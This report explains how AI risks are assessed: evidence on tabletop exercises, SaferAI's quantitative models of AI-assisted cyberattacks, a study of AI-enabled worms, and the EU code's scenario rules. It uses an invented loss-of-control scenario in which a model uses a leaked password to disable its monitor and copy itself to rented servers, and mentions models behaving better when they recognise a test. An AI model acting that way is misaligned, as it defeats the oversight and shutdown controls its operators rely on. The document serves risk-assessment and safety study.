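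The exercise may have made the doctors feel better prepared without making them so, or it may have taught them something the test didn't cover, such as who does what in an emergency. The study is too small to tell. Twenty-two doctors answered the first survey and 13 the second, so at least nine of the first group are missing from the later results. With so few doctors, the researchers could easily have missed a modest gain in knowledge.

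The gap between knowledge and confidence matters because many evaluations rely on participants' assessments of themselves. If Sena and colleagues had asked only about confidence, their exercise would have looked like a clear success. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, for example, describes an October 2022 exercise for care homes in Toronto, in which participants rated their own knowledge and preparedness on a 12-item questionnaire before and after.

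Knowledge tests can also be too easy. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review of research on preparing for outbreaks, covers one programme in which 90% of participants got full marks. Such a test can confirm that people know the basics but can't distinguish a good exercise from a mediocre one.

The CISA and RAND exercises have less evidence behind them. Neither organisation has published a test of what players knew before and after. CISA could easily check its claim that companies and agencies learned whom to contact by asking each participant to name the right contact before the exercise and again six months later.

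### Whether the response improves

The review's strongest evidence about a real emergency concerns the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Skryabina and colleagues studied a British exercise for 125 ambulance staff, hospital staff and emergency planners. Its scenario combined a suicide bombing with an attack by gunmen. According to Prashanth and colleagues, some participants later used what they had learned when responding to the Manchester attack, and the health system distributed casualties between hospitals more effectively.

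The scenario was partly wrong, since there were no gunmen in Manchester, but it was still useful because hospitals have to share out casualties after either kind of attack. This supports the argument that scenarios can prepare people for events they don't exactly describe. The resemblance isn't evidence that exercises predict attacks, though, because British planners had good reason to rehearse bombings, and an exercise about an attack that never happened attracts much less notice.

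It is also hard to say how much the exercise helped, because there is no way to know how the city would have responded without it, and the staff who took part may already have been unusually well prepared. The public inquiry into the bombing found serious failures in other parts of the response, including a delay of more than two hours before firefighters reached the scene.

The other two studies that measured results looked at preparation rather than at a disaster. American researchers followed hospitals for two years after an exercise about a school bus crash and developed measures of the hospitals' readiness to treat children. A Swedish study of a disaster medicine programme found that some participants went on to coordinate preparedness in their departments. This is encouraging, but people who volunteer for such a programme might have taken on that work anyway.

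If an AI company had taken part in an exercise before a real incident, its response to the incident could provide similar evidence. Investigators would need to ask which contacts and procedures staff used and where these came from. They would learn more if the company had written down its expected response beforehand, since people who know how a crisis ended tend to remember their preparation differently.

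### Facilitators, players and stakes

A facilitator can influence the result without intending to. If ministers in the payment exercise propose switching off every agent and the facilitator asks whether they are really sure, they may drop the idea. The notetaker then records that ministers preferred a more limited response. The facilitator may also decide when bad news arrives and whether a risky move succeeds.

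Scripts reduce the facilitator's influence. In two of the triage studies that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed, facilitators presented scenarios from a script, used standard scoring guides and practised scoring so that they would judge the same answer in the same way. But a facilitator who has to follow a script can't pursue an unexpected idea, which might be the best one. Scripts are therefore better suited to measuring performance than to finding overlooked problems. To find overlooked problems, organisers could have two facilitators run the same scenario separately and be cautious about anything that came up with only one of them.

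An exercise's results can depend on who takes part. People who think AI catastrophes are fanciful will probably decline, so those who accept may already agree with the organisers. Organisers can invite known sceptics, publish a breakdown of who took part, and run the scenario with contrasting groups. If bankers and security officials both ask for a list of affected banks, that is better evidence that the list is needed than the same request from two groups of security officials.

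Differences in rank can undermine an exercise even when the group is well chosen. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites research that identifies hierarchy and unequal power as obstacles to good exercises. A junior engineer may know that an AI agent can't be switched off safely but hesitate to contradict a minister. If players write down their answers privately before the discussion, the notetaker can record the engineer's objection even if nobody raises it aloud.

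Raising the stakes in exercises would not fix every problem with them, though critics often point out that nothing real is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students a choice of colour sequences. A student would win $25 if the chosen sequence appeared during 20 rolls. One sequence was the same as another with an extra roll added, so it could never be the better bet. Among students who played for real money, 65% chose it anyway, compared with 62% of those who only imagined the bet.

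Exercises are less reliable as tests of honesty and resolve, because participants have little at stake. An executive loses nothing by promising in an exercise to report an incident within an hour, but in a real incident the company's lawyers might want another day. Organisers can make the promise harder to give by inviting the lawyer who would have to approve the report and asking to see the company's reporting procedure.

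They can also have players carry out one part of the response for real. A bank could call the vendor's emergency number at eight on a Friday evening and time how long it takes to reach someone who is allowed to suspend the agent. In a large Irish exercise covered by the review of outbreak training, communication procedures were difficult to carry out in real time. Its organisers warned against testing too many parts of an emergency plan at once, so one phone call may be a sensible place to start.

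## Scenarios with numbers: nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

A bank that has read the payment story, or rehearsed it in an exercise, still doesn't know how much to spend on preventing it. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published nine risk models meant to answer this sort of question for cyberattacks. Each puts numbers on a threat scenario to estimate how much damage attackers would do in a year without AI and with it. The difference reflects uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what someone could do without it.

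*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Both teams overlap heavily with Touzet and colleagues, who recommended this kind of modelling. The group was therefore following its own advice, and the nine models aren't evidence that outsiders agree with it.

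SaferAI objects to the capability thresholds that most frontier developers use to decide when to act. Under these thresholds, a company adds safeguards if a model does well enough on a test of some dangerous ability. The test doesn't measure harm, so nobody can work out how much the safeguards reduce it. SaferAI wants developers to make claims that others can check. For example, a developer might say it is 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a model scores above a certain level on a test.

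SaferAI uses existing mathematics. As Touzet and colleagues note, FAIR, a widely used framework for cyber risk, already expresses expected losses in dollars, and researchers have proposed combining it with the kind of network SaferAI uses. SaferAI adds a link between the estimates and AI test scores.

### Choosing the scenarios

The researchers described each possible attack by its actor, its target and its vector (the route the attack takes). They classified actors on a five-level scale from RAND. The lowest level is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. The middle level is a criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million, and the highest is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

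They then combined actors, targets and vectors, and worked with four cybersecurity experts to reduce the list to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that are already common and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. They kept only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

Even if AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios, readers can infer little about the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse, because the researchers had left out attacks where they expected AI to have no effect.

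### An example with invented numbers

SaferAI calculates the expected harm in each scenario by multiplying four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals try to trick banks' payment agents into sending them money. An attempt succeeds if the agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice and the money then leaves before the bank stops it. Each step works 20% of the time, so the chance of success is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Now suppose AI helps the criminals write better instructions, so the first step works 40% of the time, and also slightly increases the other three factors. All the figures in this table are invented.

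| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 19% |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 15% |
| Chance of success | 4% | 8% | 2 | 58% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 | 8% |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $66 million | 3.3 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The chance of success doubled and the total rose 3.3 times, so the chance of success accounts for log 2 ÷ log 3.3, or 58%, of the rise. SaferAI divides up the change in the same way. The method is a simple case of the Shapley value, which divides credit among several causes.

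The better hidden instructions are clearly the main reason for the rise, but the bank doesn't have to fix that step, because halving any factor halves the total. If stopping the money on its way out is cheaper than teaching the agent to ignore bad invoices, the bank should start there, even though AI didn't make that step easier for the criminals.

### Estimating a world without AI

Each factor in the real models needs a baseline value for attackers who get little or no help from AI. SaferAI's most detailed example is ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) aimed at firms with about 75 to 250 employees. The attackers work in groups of about ten, and they also steal data and threaten to publish it.

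Murray and colleagues estimate that ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% succeed and that each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of roughly $102 million a year. Most of this is the cost of recovery, at $650,000 per successful attack, compared with $165,000 for ransom.

The researchers published their working, which shows how much of it is guesswork. To estimate the number of groups, they started with an assumed 700 affiliates, crews that use ransomware supplied by a larger gang. They assumed that 200 of these were teams of about ten people and that 80 of those teams attacked firms of the right size, then narrowed the number further to ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40. For ransoms, they assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, which they estimated by scaling up a survey's typical payment of $106,000.

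They also checked whether the results made sense. By their figures, each gang member would earn perhaps $150,000 a year after costs, which seems plausible for Russian specialists who might earn $30,000 in a legal job. If every affiliate earned at the same rate, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that one analysis firm reported for 2024.

These checks can catch a large error in what a single group earns. But both start from one group's income, so neither depends on how many groups there are. The gang members' incomes and the worldwide total would look just as reasonable whether the true number was three or 30.

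Better data would be hard to find. Calculating a success rate requires counting both successes and failures, but criminals don't publish accounts of their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation.

### From test scores to attacks

The next step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurements that serve as evidence about a risk people can't measure directly. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which some attackers had AI and others didn't, but nobody can run one on a state's best spies, and an experiment can test only AI that already exists.

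SaferAI therefore used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It considered about two dozen and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty so that they could ask experts how an AI able to solve everything up to a given task would help an attacker.

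Real AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the researchers could use came from an OpenAI system that had found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, the closest total that doesn't exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as if it could solve those 14. The procedure is consistent, but the system had solved only two of those tasks, along with three much harder ones.

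The benchmarks also fit some factors badly. SaferAI uses Cybench as the indicator of how well criminals extort a payment, reasoning that its code-breaking puzzles partly indicate how well attackers can encrypt data. Murray and colleagues concede that neither benchmark is ideal for this and that ransom size may have little to do with either.

### Asking the experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts about estimating uplift, and nine agreed. They worked only on the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five difficulty levels on each of the scenario's ten factors. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates, as in other Delphi studies.

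This takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

### Combining uncertain estimates

SaferAI combines the estimates for each scenario in a Bayesian network. In this diagram, each factor is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. In the payment example, one arrow would run from the AI's test score to the chance that the agent obeys the hidden instructions, and another from there to the chance that the money gets out. If an analyst enters a higher test score, the network updates the probabilities that depend on it.

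In SaferAI's networks, each step of an attack either works or fails, and one failure ends the attack. The experts therefore only need to estimate the chance that each step works, given that the one before it worked. The networks can't represent an attacker who gets in clumsily and leaves traces that make the later steps harder.

The experts gave ranges, so the final estimate must also be a range, which Monte Carlo simulation produces. A computer picks a random value for each factor from an expert's range, favouring the values the expert considers likely, then multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the final estimate is. SaferAI takes all the values in each round from the same expert, so a pessimist's high estimate of the number of attackers is multiplied by the same pessimist's estimate of damage.

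For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' answers produce these results:

| AI available to attackers | Low end (5% of results are lower) | Most common result | High end (5% of results are higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest tasks used from both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

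AI may have made a difference even though the most common result in the first row is almost the same as the baseline of $102 million. The baseline comes from multiplying the best guesses together, and a simulation's average can be much higher than its most common result because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. The width of the range is more informative. With the AI of October 2025, the high end is about 200 times the low end.

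### What the nine models found

SaferAI compared the average yearly damage with and without AI.

| Scenario | Attacker | Change with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing emails | Amateur | Rose, more than in any other scenario |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three criminals | Rose |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three criminals | Rose |
| Knocking an online service offline | About ten criminals | Rose |
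| Ransomware, smaller firm | About ten criminals | Rose |
| Ransomware, large firm | About ten criminals | Fell |
| Sabotage of a regional power network | State-level team | Rose |
| Sabotage of a large power network | State-level team | Rose |
| Espionage against an arms manufacturer | A leading state's best unit | Fell |

Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The direction of the changes is more useful, though it also needs careful interpretation.

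The method partly explains the two falls. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could hinder or mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone can lower an average. SaferAI calculates the average of an uncertain quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the number of attackers ranges from one to 40 and is most likely ten, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps ten as the most likely number but gives a range of seven to 13, the average is 10, and the estimated risk falls by about a quarter.

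Amateur phishing shows the largest rise, because the simulated experts rated AI as already good at personalising emails and researching targets. Across the other scenarios, the models show no clear link between attackers' skill and how much AI helps them, although people often assume that AI mainly helps novices.

No single factor explains the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main factor in any scenario. The simulated experts reasoned that a gang that attacks more often needs more infrastructure and attracts more police attention. If they are right, defenders who expect AI to bring mainly more attacks from existing gangs may be preparing for the wrong change.

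Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger targets. For ransomware, it mostly did not. More groups attacked smaller firms, but the number attacking large firms hardly changed. For power networks, the evidence was mixed. More attackers turned to large networks as AI improved, but successful attacks on large networks increased less than those on small networks.

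### How the simulated experts compared with people

Only the ransomware scenario for smaller firms has estimates from both humans and simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that a step would succeed were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

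These differences grow when the model multiplies the estimates together. If simulated experts gave figures for attackers, attempts and damage that were each half the human figure, their total would be an eighth of the humans'. In SaferAI's comparison, the humans predicted a much larger increase in overall risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

The other eight models may therefore understate the risk, as SaferAI suggests. But this assumes that the humans were right, and there is no record of real attacks to check their estimates against. They were nine volunteers, and some of their answers were odd. One gave attackers with AI a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was.

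Some of the experts also seem to have misjudged their own uncertainty. An expert who disagrees with everyone else should usually be less sure and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

The simulated experts made a different mistake. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. An attacker could ignore the AI's extra abilities, so it should never be less useful. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but one AI model played all five, so their agreement doesn't necessarily indicate confidence.

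### How long the estimates last

SaferAI designed its risk models to stay usable as AI improves. When a new AI system comes out, an analyst can enter its test scores and get a new estimate without consulting the experts again. This is useful because scores change quickly. A leading OpenAI model solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving about half.

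The "current" AI in the published results is now more than a year old. Even at the time, it was probably weaker than the best AI available, because the public results for BountyBench did not yet include the newest systems. For a developer about to release a leading model in late 2026, the estimates for an AI that has mastered both benchmarks are probably more relevant, but the human experts were least certain about those estimates.

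Once a system can solve every task, a far more capable successor gets the same score and therefore the same estimate of risk. SaferAI would then need harder tests, and experts would have to make new estimates for them.

The rest of the model also goes out of date. SaferAI assumes that defences stay as they are while attackers improve, because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. If banks and software companies also use AI to find and repair their weaknesses, the same test score will correspond to less harm than it did in 2025. Criminals also change their methods, and ransom payments can rise or fall severalfold from one year to the next.

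### A different approach: AI-enabled worms

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) is a second attempt to put numbers on AI and cyberattacks. It starts with one dangerous ability and doesn't rely on a benchmark. The paper looks at worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya destroyed or locked data and did enormous damage worldwide.

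The researchers concluded from past cases that the main obstacle for attackers is finding a rare kind of flaw that lets a worm spread through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. They split the risk into attackers' ability, their willingness to use it, and the damage that would follow. They then ran a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good track records.

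GovAI estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers overcome that obstacle, worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. Survey respondents also considered what would happen if the ability were widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two to five times, to tens of billions of dollars.

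This approach has some advantages over SaferAI's. A developer can test directly for the ability that matters, without guessing from a competition puzzle what a criminal gang could do. It also treats an attacker's willingness separately from ability, which matters for worms because they are hard to control and may hit the attacker's own country.

Asking about the chance of a $10 billion attack also helps distinguish rare disasters from steady losses with the same average cost. Suppose a $10 billion worm has a 1% chance of striking each year. Its expected cost is $100 million a year, about the same as SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against smaller firms. The ransomware would cause many small losses every year, which insurers can plan for. The worm would probably cause no losses for decades, then more damage at once than firms and insurers could handle. SaferAI acknowledges that its method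 handles such rare disasters poorly and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of losses above a certain size.

The worm study covers only one type of attack, and its sample was small. GovAI calls all the estimates highly uncertain but thinks they make an initial case for developers to test for this ability and consider safeguards if they find it. The experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would help most.

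Other researchers ask about the outcome directly, with no causal path, so a developer can't tell from their results which step to block. In a survey between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that both experts and forecasters with strong records thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. For many questions, respondents had to assume a particular pace of AI progress, which helps to separate the danger of rapid progress from other dangers.

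### Do the numbers mislead?

Critics of this kind of modelling argue that it makes guesses look more reliable than they are. The figure of $103 million a year comes from an AI model playing five experts, on top of a baseline calculated by assuming 700 criminal crews. A minister who hears the figure may think somebody measured it.

A more serious version of the objection concerns the model's structure. Experts may agree on narrow questions, such as the chance that one step of an attack works, but disagree about the total. The modeller's choice of factors and the links between them then determines the answer, and most of the experts might reject that choice if asked. SaferAI's structure leaves out several effects that could change the total a great deal: profitable attacks attract imitators, large losses push companies to improve their defences, and governments may step in if the damage gets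 bad enough. An expert who estimates the total directly can at least try to take these into account.

SaferAI replies that an explicit model lets people see exactly where they disagree, and its workshop gives some support for this. When the nine experts discussed whether AI would create more ransomware groups, some thought newcomers could start up without joining an existing gang's network, for instance by reusing old ransomware code. Others said the hardest barriers were getting accepted by a gang, which may demand a deposit, and having a name that victims take seriously, neither of which AI can supply. Two analysts who had each said only that AI makes ransomware "significantly" worse might never have discovered this difference. Once analysts know about it, they can look for evidence, such as whether new groups appear without links to existing gangs.

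Experts at the workshop had a similar disagreement about ransom negotiations. Some thought an AI good at hacking would also be good at persuading victims to pay. Others replied that developers now train models so heavily on technical tasks that skill at hacking no longer implies skill at persuasion. Researchers could test this, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench does.

Numbers also make a prediction easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If losses hardly change the following year, somebody has to explain why, whereas a prediction that risk will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome. This advantage is still mostly theoretical, because SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents.

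The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 faced the same criticism. The American nuclear regulator partly disowned it in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island made the study's approach more credible. SaferAI hopes its own approach will follow a similar path. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because reactor engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail, and attackers, unlike valves, change their behaviour when defences improve.

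The reply is therefore convincing only for some uses. A model like SaferAI's can help people find the assumption they disagree about, or notice that no good test exists for an important step, but regulators can't yet use it to decide whether an AI system is within a legal limit. If the limit were $500 million a year, the range of $9 million to $1.7 billion would fall on both sides of it. Anyone who passes on the results should quote the range before the single figure, and say whether the estimates came from people or from an AI model.

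Testing the two methods against each other would also be useful. One panel of experts could estimate total ransomware losses for the coming year, and another could estimate each factor separately. Comparing both answers with the actual losses would show whether breaking the question into parts makes estimates more accurate or only makes them look more rigorous.

### Who has used the models, and what they lack

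SaferAI designed its method with the risks named in the European code of practice in mind. It says it has begun working with government AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organisations build their own risk models. This suggests official interest in the method, but neither SaferAI nor these bodies have pointed to a release decision, safeguard or rule that changed because of the nine models. Such a change would be worrying, because SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the numbers without further validation.

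The researchers have shared far more than most people who write threat scenarios. They published the stories, the causal structure and many of the probabilities, along with the full baseline for one scenario. This probably doesn't help attackers much, because the researchers used public sources for the baseline and described attacks in general terms.

Information has mostly flowed in one direction. Murray and colleagues include people from Cisco, RAND and several security companies and universities, but nobody from a frontier developer. Developers could fill one gap quite easily by listing which benchmark tasks a model passed and failed. Anthropic had published only Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score on 37 Cybench tasks and its results for three broad levels of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had to infer which tasks the model could probably solve.

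Other gaps would take more effort to fill. Developers can see how criminals try to misuse their models, security companies investigate attacks that never become public, and insurers know what recovery costs. Researchers at Google, for example, used the company's records of more than 12,000 real incidents to study which parts of an attack AI makes cheaper. SaferAI had no comparable data, and its estimate of how many groups attack smaller firms rests largely on assumptions that a police force or a large insurer might be able to correct.

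## The European code that asks developers to write risk scenarios and report them

SaferAI wrote its cyberattack scenarios without help from the companies that build the models. In the European Union, most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice that commits them to writing risk scenarios for their own models. The code is linked to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The developers must also report their conclusions to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.

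### What the law requires and what the code adds

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Systemic risk is a large-scale risk, specific to the most capable models, of serious damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

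The request for scenarios comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, not from Article 55 itself. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the chapter can use it to show that it complies with Article 55, although the drafters warn that this isn't conclusive evidence. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. It could leave out scenarios if it had another adequate method of assessing the risks.

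In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no model with systemic risk and so don't have to write scenarios.

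### One scenario from start to finish

Suppose a developer plans to sell a new model and already uses it to run experiments on the company's own computers. The figures in this example are invented.

The developer first identifies the risks (Measure 2.1) by drawing up a list from five broad types, using what it knows about incidents, near misses and similar models. It must include four risks that the drafters chose, even if its staff find them far-fetched: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

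The developer then writes scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2). One for loss of control might go like this:

1. Staff let the model run experiments for days without supervision.
2. An automatic monitor stops any job that uses too much computing power.
3. The model finds a password that an engineer left in a file, and uses it to switch off the monitor.
4. It rents outside servers through the company's account and starts copies of itself, so that the experiment will finish even if somebody stops the original.
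5. Staff miss the alert about the new servers. By the time they notice, the copies have spread to other companies' systems and are disrupting essential services.

The code does not require this much detail. Measure 2.2, a single sentence, asks for "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and level of detail to the developer. The glossary adds very little, defining a systemic risk scenario as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise". A developer could write "the model evades oversight and staff cannot shut it down" and claim to have met the measure. But nobody could design a test from that sentence, because it doesn't mention a monitor, a password or an alert.

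Next, the developer gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model (Measure 3.1), for instance from research, incident databases and expert interviews. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, so step 5 seems plausible.

The developer must also test the model with state-of-the-art methods (Measure 3.2), including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. For example, it could build a replica of its computer system, leave a password in a file and give the model 500 long jobs. Suppose the model switches off the monitor in 30 of them (6%) and then starts copies of itself in three of those 30 (10%). Suppose also that staff miss one alert in five in a separate drill. Three runs are not much to base a rate on, and the model may have behaved better than usual because it recognised the test. The code treats holding back in this way as deception and asks developers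 to document how the test differs from real use.

The next step is risk modelling (Measure 3.3), in which the developer must build on its scenarios. The drafters avoid the term "threat modelling" because it can be confused with the cybersecurity term. Ziosi, a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the chapter, and colleagues also point out this confusion. In the example, the chance that a single job ends in harm is 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.12%. If the company runs 1,000 such jobs a year and they are independent, the chance that at least one ends in harm is 1 − 0.9988¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 70%.

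The developer then has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4), but it can choose the format. "0.12% per job", "70% per year" and "moderate" could all describe the same result, and an official might draw quite different conclusions depending on which one they saw.

Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers that the developer has defined itself (Commitment 4). For loss of control, these tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests were too weak or its safeguards fail.

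Suppose tier 2 begins when a model switches off its monitor in more than 5% of test runs. The new model is in tier 2, and the developer decides that the risk is unacceptable without more safeguards. It removes stored passwords, requires a person to approve new servers and repeats the process. If the model now switches off the monitor in only one run in 1,000 and the other chances stay the same, the yearly risk falls to about 2%. The developer then has to justify accepting 2%, because the drafters set no limit.

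The timing is a weakness in this case. Developers must, at a minimum, complete the full process before they put a model on the market. Until then, they mostly have to run lighter tests at points they choose themselves, such as the end of a training stage. If those tests raised no concern, the model could work unsupervised inside the company for months before anyone took the scenario through the full process.

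### What the AI Office, the public and rivals see

Developers report to the AI Office in two main documents. In the framework, a company describes its general procedures and risk tiers. In a model report, it explains why it considers a particular model safe enough.

| In the example | What the AI Office receives | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| The risk tiers | The unredacted framework, within five business days of its approval | A summary, where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk |
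| The five-step scenario | A description of the risk modelling results, but no explicit requirement to include the steps | No specific requirement |
| The estimate of 70% or "moderate" | The estimate and the reasons for it | A high-level description of the results |
| The 500 test runs | All relevant results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation | A high-level description of the results |
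| The decision to release the model | A detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | No specific requirement |
| A real escape that causes a serious cybersecurity breach | A first report within five days of learning that the model was involved | No specific requirement |

The second row matters most for sharing scenarios. A developer has to describe the results of its risk modelling, but the list of required contents doesn't specifically include the scenarios behind them. The same measure covers "any information relevant to understanding" the results, so the AI Office could reasonably argue that the five steps belong in the report. The Office can also ask for records of important decisions. But a company could still plausibly argue that one paragraph and a rating of "moderate" are enough.

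The AI Office may also receive the information after the model's release. A developer must normally provide the model report by the day it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 more business days, provided it sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. The interim report doesn't have to describe the risk modelling, so customers could be using the model for three weeks before officials see how the developer reached its estimate.

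Rival developers have no right to see any of this beyond what a company publishes. The code encourages developers to share testing methods and work together, but it doesn't create a channel for exchanging scenarios. The AI Office could partly fill this gap, because developers must take account of relevant information that it sends them. An official who read about the password in one company's report could warn the others to look for stored passwords, though the AI Act's confidentiality rules would limit how much the official could reveal.

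Some companies have publicly described how they follow the code. For example, Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code shortly before enforcement began. Readers of a published framework or model report can check whether its scenarios name the steps in order and the points where a safeguard might fail. A summary may omit these details even if the original includes them, because developers can remove information that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets.

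### Forecasting the next risk tier

A developer must also estimate in its framework, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give the estimate as a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain its assumptions. It may also draw on aggregate forecasts made with other developers.

The Signatory Taskforce discussed these aggregate forecasts on 27 March 2026. The signatories set up this group to help them apply the code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it.

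In an invented example, five developers expect to reach their next loss-of-control tier in March 2027, April 2027, June 2027, December 2028 and January 2029. The average of their estimates is December 2027, when none of them expects to reach it. The median, June 2027, is closer to the three earliest estimates but does not show the 18-month gap before the fourth. A government preparing for this tier would care most about March 2027, since one model may be enough to cause harm, and neither figure shows that date.

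Another problem is that each company defines its own tiers and forecasts when it will reach the next one. One developer may be predicting when its model can switch off a simple monitor, and another when its model can survive for weeks on stolen servers. An average of those dates doesn't describe any single event. The forecasts would be easier to interpret if the companies answered the same question, such as when any of them will have a model that can keep copies of itself running for a week. They could then publish the earliest date and the range as well as the median.

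Combining the forecasts still makes sense, because a company's own date can reveal when it plans to release a model, and competition law discourages rivals from exchanging that kind of strategic information. An average reveals less, but members of a small group can still use it to learn about each other's dates. The developer that expects January 2029 can remove its own estimate from the average and find that the other four expect September 2027 on average. If only two companies took part, each could calculate the other's date exactly.

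The AI Office can still see each company's estimate if the forecasts are combined, because it already receives the unredacted frameworks that contain them. Officials could check whether a company's private estimate matches what it says in public. This check would be less useful if companies copied the shared forecast instead of thinking about their own plans.

According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office used the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, to explain how developers can improve their risk assessments with records of how their models are used after release. In the example, developers could look for jobs in which a customer's copy of the model searched for passwords without being asked.

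The group also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies use to let themselves advance a model if a competitor has already released something unsafe. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Otherwise, one careless release could lead other companies to loosen their limits, and a forecast that rivals are about to cross a risk tier might encourage a company to cross it too.

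### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models and order changes. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These experts could help judge scenarios, since an official may not know whether a model could plausibly rent its own servers.

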